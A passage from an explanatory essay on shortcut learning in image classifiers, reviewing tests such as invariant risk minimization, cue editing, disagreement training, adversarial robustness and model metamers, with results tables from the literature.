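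| Feature and task | Real? | Stable link? | Intended concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow's outline, for "cow" | Yes | Mostly, though not among plastic cows | Close to it |
| Grass, for "cow" | Yes | No, if cows also stand on beaches | No |
| A watermark, for "carton" | Yes, in ImageNet's training pictures | No | No |
| The brightness of the night, for the tides | Yes | Largely | No |
| Invisible patterns, for CIFAR-10's classes | Many are | For ordinary pictures from the same source, but not altered ones | No |

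An intended concept can also lack a real pattern in the data. For example, an employer might want a network to judge honesty from photographs of faces. Everyone may understand what "honest" means, but there is little reason to expect a photograph to show whether someone is honest. Several networks could agree on which faces look honest without detecting honesty, because they might have learned a real and even stable pattern in how the people who supplied the labels judge faces.

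## Tests: how to tell a meaningful abstraction from a shared shortcut

To find out whether a cow classifier relies on the animal or the grass, researchers need cases where the two cues lead to different answers, and ordinary training data may not contain any.

### Why one dataset is not enough

Suppose every cow in a fixed set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One annotator labelled the pictures by looking at the animals. Another, who has an odd idea of what "cow" means, looked only at the ground. Their labels are identical. An algorithm that receives only the labelled pictures has the same input in either case, so the rule it returns can't depend on which annotator supplied the labels. Whatever rule it returns will disagree with one of them about a cow on a beach.

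Testing on a random part of the same collection doesn't help, and neither does collecting more pictures of the same kind. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, state the problem formally. For a given source of data, they define the set of all rules whose average error is at most a small number ε:

F^ε = {f : error(f) ≤ ε}.

The animal rule and the ground rule are both in this set. Any two rules in the set give nearly identical answers on data from that source, so those data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

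Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call such a task underspecified. In one of their examples, three models gave identical answers to most questions about a set of pictures but relied on different parts of each picture. Choosing between such models often requires knowledge specific to the task. Shape is the right cue for recognising birds in a street, but colour or texture may be better for traffic signs or medical scans.

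A few exceptions can supply the missing information. If ten pictures show cows on sand and are labelled "cow", a rule based on the animal fits the data better than one based on the ground. A network may still memorise the ten pictures and keep its old rule, as the networks of Shah and colleagues did with many of their exceptions. Pretraining can also help, but only because it brings in data from elsewhere. All five tests below also depend on information that the original labelled pictures lack.

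### Comparing environments

If the pictures come from several environments, the link between grass and cows may be stronger in some than in others. Arjovsky and colleagues based a training method on this, called invariant risk minimization (IRM). It looks for a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimises

Σₑ [error in e + λ × (slope in e)²].

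The slope is how quickly the error in environment e would change if someone multiplied all the network's scores by a number slightly above or below 1. It is zero if the scores are scaled correctly for that environment. The number λ sets how heavily the method penalises a nonzero slope.

Suppose the ground matches the animal in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. A network that uses only the ground might be 85% confident in its predictions. That is too high for the first country and too low for the second, so the network incurs a penalty in both. A rule based on the outline that is right 75% of the time in each country can be 75% confident everywhere and incur no penalty. If λ is large enough, the method selects the outline, although the ground is more accurate in both countries.

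Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Coloured MNIST, which has the same percentages. The task was to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They reversed the labels of a quarter of the pictures, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures.

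| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered accuracy by about 17 points in the training environments and raised it by about 50 in the test environment. Minimising the error in the worst training environment would not have the same effect because, as Arjovsky and colleagues show, it amounts to minimising a weighted average of the errors, which still rewards any cue that helps in all the training environments.

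Two training environments were enough here because colour was the only planted shortcut. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in general. In their model, each input mixes stable features with d unstable ones, whose link to the label varies between environments. If the mixture is linear and the data are unlimited, IRM needs more than d environments for its optimal solution to be a rule that uses only stable features. With d or fewer, some rule that uses unstable features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower error.

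For example, if grass and blue sky are both unstable cues for "cow", their strengths might be 3 and 1 in one country but 1 and 3 in another. Each cue varies, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both countries, so IRM has no basis for rejecting it. A third country with strengths of 2 and 1 would show that the sum is also unstable, because it would be 3 there. Real photographs may contain many such cues, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far fewer environments than unstable features.

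Their result for nonlinear mixtures is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that matches the stable rule on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained one in a sufficiently different environment. If the unstable cues' correlation with the label is reversed there, the predictor is almost always wrong. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and that IRM would hardly penalise it, but not that training would usually find it.

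The compression theory of Marty and colleagues suggests one way something similar could happen. With more than N_max pictures, a network may memorise the marks each camera leaves. It could then place 80% confidence in the ground in one country and 90% in the other, avoiding the penalty while still using the shortcut.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* found that the practical form of IRM can miss the stable rule and do worse than ordinary training, even in a version of Coloured MNIST reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In one problem case, shape is wrong about the label 10% of the time, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other.

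Results on realistic data are mixed. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which every method tested for generalising to new kinds of pictures lost its advantage when researchers could not tune it using performance outside the training distribution. Grunenwald and colleagues had clearer success with the environment-comparing method, but they tested it against shortcuts they had planted themselves.

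This test does not detect a cue whose link to the label is equally strong in every environment. Lee and colleagues describe X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A network can learn to rely on the drain and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. Comparing hospitals might not expose this shortcut, because hospitals generally treat the condition in similar ways, but comparing treated and untreated patients would.

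The test can also raise false alarms. If fog often hides the animals in one country, their outlines become less reliable there, and the test penalizes a simple outline rule too. The result also depends on how researchers divide the data. Two random halves of one collection have the same correlations, so comparing them doesn't help distinguish a shortcut from a meaningful abstraction. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data by an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations and destroy the stable one.

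### Editing one cue

Researchers can change one cue themselves and leave everything else alone, rather than look for environments that already differ in the right way. If a classifier relies on the animal, replacing a cow with a camel should change its prediction, but replacing the grass under the cow with sand should not. If it relies on the ground, the results should be reversed.

Most networks fall somewhere in between. Suppose one gives these probabilities of "cow":

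| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 98% | 40% |
| Camel | 55% | 3% |

Changing the ground lowers the probability by 58 points under a cow and 52 under a camel. Changing the animal lowers it by 43 points on grass and 37 on sand. The network uses both cues but relies more on the ground. An ordinary test with cows on grass and camels on sand would not show this, because the network classifies both correctly.

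The background swaps of Xiao and colleagues and the watermarks that Li and colleagues added were tests of this kind. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues went further by varying four cues in the same pictures. Each picture had four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training pictures, every tile identified the label. In each of four test sets, the researchers kept one tile informative and randomized the other three, so a network could do well only if it used the informative tile.

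They trained 32 networks with different random seeds and repeated the experiment five times. All the networks relied only on the handwritten digit. The best accuracy was 99.7% when only the digit was informative and about 50% (chance) when only one of the other tiles was informative. A researcher who looked only for agreement would have found 160 networks with the same rule, although three other rules fitted the training labels equally well.

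This test gives the most direct evidence that a network's answers depend on a particular cue, but someone first has to suspect that the cue matters, as with the Chinese characters on cartons. Editing one cue at a time can also miss cues that substitute for each other, as the background and the object did in the experiment with city and country cars. Testing every combination avoids this problem, but ten cues that can each be present or absent would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of every picture.

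Some cues are also hard to change separately. Repainting an elephant's skin may blur its outline, pasting in a new background leaves unnatural edges, and removing "not" from a sentence usually reverses its meaning.

### Training models to disagree

Researchers can also train several models on the same labels and push them to solve the task in different ways, without naming the cues in advance. If the data support both a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground, the two should turn up in different models.

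The method of Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input value would affect a network's score. Two networks that both look at the digit tend to have gradients that point in similar directions. The researchers therefore added a penalty for similar gradients to the usual training objective:

total = prediction errors + λ × Σ (gradient of model i · gradient of model j).

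The sum covers all pairs of models and all training examples. The table shows the best accuracy any network in a collection achieved when only one tile was informative.

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 networks with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
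| Trained with only that tile informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

With the penalty, each network typically specialised in one tile, and together they used all four. Harder tiles required more networks before one learned a good rule. Even with 96 networks, the best one specialising in the vehicle was 7 points below what this kind of network could achieve with the vehicle as its only cue.

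The gains on photographs were much smaller. In one collection, the training pictures showed people doing six activities, each in a typical place, such as climbing on rock. The test pictures showed the same activities in other places, such as climbing on ice. The penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 networks from 64.9% to 67.1%. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues point out that the same pictures and labels could train a network to recognise places, so nothing in the training data marks the person as the right cue.

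Two networks' gradients can also differ only for changes that never occur in photographs, such as a change to one isolated pixel. These differences don't matter, so Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad added a second penalty that discourages sensitivity to unnatural changes.

Lee and colleagues train one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head learns to predict the training labels, but they also minimise the mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled pictures from the setting where the model will be used. Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one answer from another.

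Suppose the unlabelled pictures show cows and camels on grass and sand in all four combinations, equally often. A head that classifies by the animal and a head that classifies by the ground then agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero. If the unlabelled pictures again show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, the two heads always agree and their mutual information is 1 bit, so the method cannot separate the two rules.

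Rewarding disagreement alone could give a misleading result, because one head could give the opposite of another's answer on every new picture while using the same cue. The mutual information would still be 1 bit, since either answer determines the other, so the method of Lee and colleagues discourages this too. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) does train for disagreement. Its method, D-BAT, starts with an ordinary model and trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on out-of-distribution pictures.

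None of these methods identifies which rule people intended. For that, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between an animal rule and a ground rule. In principle, five correct labels could pick out one of 32 rules, if each picture split the remaining rules in half. In experiments where the shortcut always matched the training labels, their method with four labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

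A person can also choose a head by looking at maps of which parts of a picture each one uses. This needs no new labels, but it works only because the person already knows which part of the picture is the cow.

Finding a second rule shows that ordinary networks could have agreed on the grass merely because grass was easier to learn. If the test finds no second rule, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because these methods are most likely to miss hard cues. They also miss a cue that correlates with the label in the unlabelled pictures as well.

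### Training for robustness

Adversarial training repeatedly changes each picture slightly, in the way that most harms the network's answer, and trains the network to answer correctly anyway. Rules that rely on faint, invisible patterns stop working. If those patterns are shortcuts and only a few rules still work after the changes, networks trained this way should end up more alike than ordinary ones.

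Jones and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, found some support for this. They showed that features that occur together in pictures inflate the usual similarity scores. After correcting for this, they found that ordinary networks with different architectures had much less in common than researchers had thought. Robust networks, however, tended towards the same representations regardless of architecture. Similarly, *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reported that, after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, networks with different architectures ignored many of the same changes to a picture.

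*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets, and found mixed results. On the full ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only one of the measures was significantly related to robustness when the networks processed ordinary images.

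More importantly, the robust networks' predictions agreed less often. Their lower accuracy could explain part of this, since networks that make more mistakes have more ways to differ, but it cannot explain all of it. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the last layer of each robust ImageNet network and trained only the new layer, the networks became less accurate but agreed more often than ordinary networks did. The original disagreement therefore came largely from how the last layers used similar representations. Three of the four measures also gave higher similarity on pictures where two networks disagreed than on pictures where they agreed.

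The other way to seek robustness is to change the network's input. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) drew on the way human eyes constantly move and see much of a scene blurred. They gave a network four versions of each CIFAR picture at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour. They also combined predictions from several layers, because when an attack fooled the final layer, predictions from earlier layers were often still correct.

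With these changes, the network classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks, without any adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it classified 48% correctly. The attacks that did fool it often altered pictures in ways that made sense to people. An attack might add recognisable features of the new class, whereas earlier attacks had added apparent noise. This looked like evidence that the network had learned something much closer to human concepts.

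*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that most of the defense's apparent robustness was not real. An attack normally finds harmful changes by following the gradient of the network's error. The defense's random noise and its way of combining layers made this gradient almost useless, so standard attacks failed even where harmful changes existed. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many runs and attacked a simplified version of the network, then applied the changes they found to the real one. Using the publicly released code, they reduced accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

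Some of the successful attacks produced changes that people could interpret, such as making a cat look more like a dog, but others did not. A network can therefore respond to human-like features and still rely heavily on patterns that people cannot see. This weakens the apple example, which relied on training at several resolutions, as support for the convergent abstraction hypothesis.

Robustness training targets cues that small changes to an image can disrupt, and a grassy background is not one of them. The attacks on CIFAR could change each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Changes that small can't turn a meadow into a desert, so a network that relies on the meadow can still pass the test. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues also note that Shah and colleagues found adversarial training ineffective against simplicity bias.

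### Building inputs that match a representation

A researcher can also start from what a network computes for one input and search for other inputs that produce the same result. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call such inputs model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The word comes from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person.

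To make one, the researcher records the numbers that one layer of the network computes for a photograph of a cow. A computer then gradually adjusts a different picture until that layer computes nearly the same numbers for it. Anything in the photograph that the layer doesn't encode can change. If the layer encodes only the type of ground, the result could be an empty meadow. If it encodes the animal but not the ground, the cow should be recognisable but the grass may be gone.

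*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises what Feather and colleagues found when they asked people to classify such pictures. People could recognise some metamers made from early layers, but those made from deep layers looked like noise, and people's accuracy was close to chance. The same thing happened with sound, when people had to identify which of 793 words they heard. Of the remedies that Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training helped the most, but none closed the gap between people and networks.

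Other networks usually fail to recognise these pictures too. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), about 25 networks that were not used to make the metamers usually recognised fewer than 20% of those made from late layers. This casts some doubt on the idea that networks share one representation of the world. Two networks can give the same answers for ordinary photographs while ignoring very different things.

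The recognition rate stayed high when the researchers made each metamer from several convolutional networks at once, and people could also recognise those pictures. However, other networks recognised fewer of the metamers made from early layers. As with ensembles of reward models, combining networks removes the quirks of single members but not a shortcut that all of them share. If every network encoded grass and not the animal, the metamer could be a picture of a meadow that they all labelled "cow".

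A person looking at that meadow would notice that the cow was missing. The test's main strength is that it can reveal a cue nobody had thought of. Klabunde and colleagues give an example of a good result, using a related technique called image inversion. It starts from a photograph of a different class and alters it until a late layer responds as it would to the target picture. When the target was a fish against a dark background, two robust networks with different architectures produced pictures with the fish's fins and texture but without the dark background. Ordinary networks produced pictures that looked almost identical to the starting photograph, so a person could not tell what those networks had used.

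Robust networks also agreed with each other more than ordinary networks did on inverted pictures, but less on normal photographs. They extracted more similar features without producing more similar answers from them.

The test works less well if a layer encodes both cues. The rebuilt picture will then show a cow on grass, whichever cue the final layer uses. People are also slow and expensive judges, and they may miss a small mark in a corner. *MAME* describes a method in which people's responses guide the search for metamers.

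### Five tests against four artifacts

The table applies the five tests to a more elaborate cow classifier, which takes a short caption as input along with the photograph. Besides the grass, it has three possible shortcuts: the texture of the cows' coats, a watermark that a farming agency put on its pictures, and the word "peaceful", which annotators often used in captions about cows. Many of the entries are predictions, because researchers have not tried every test on every kind of artifact.

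| Test | Texture of the coat | Grass in the background | Agency's watermark | The word "peaceful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare environments | Exposed if one source has drawings or statues | Exposed if the share of cows on grass varies | Exposed if another source has no watermark | Exposed if other annotators write differently |
| Edit the cue | Possible, but repainting may blur the outline | Exposed by moving the cow to sand | Exposed by adding the mark to camels | Exposed by moving the word to camel captions |
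| Train models to disagree | May separate coat from outline if new pictures include statues | May separate ground from animal if new pictures include cows on sand | May find the mark if some new cow pictures lack it | May find the word if new captions vary |
| Train for robustness | Removes faint patterns but not bold ones | Escapes | Escapes if the mark is easy to see | No direct equivalent, since changing one word can change the meaning |
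| Match a representation | Could show patches of hide without a cow | Could show an empty meadow | Could show the mark without a cow | Difficult, since words cannot change gradually |

Robustness training is the weakest test for these artifacts, because people can see or read all four. It is more useful against the invisible patterns behind adversarial examples.

The other tests work best in combination. Training models to disagree and building matching pictures can both turn up cues that nobody suspected, but neither measures how much an ordinary classifier relies on them. Once researchers have a candidate cue, they can edit it in pictures and measure the effect on the classifier. Comparing environments then shows whether the cue's link to the label varies where people want to use the classifier. If the link doesn't vary, the cue is not spurious there, even if the network misclassifies every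 edited picture.
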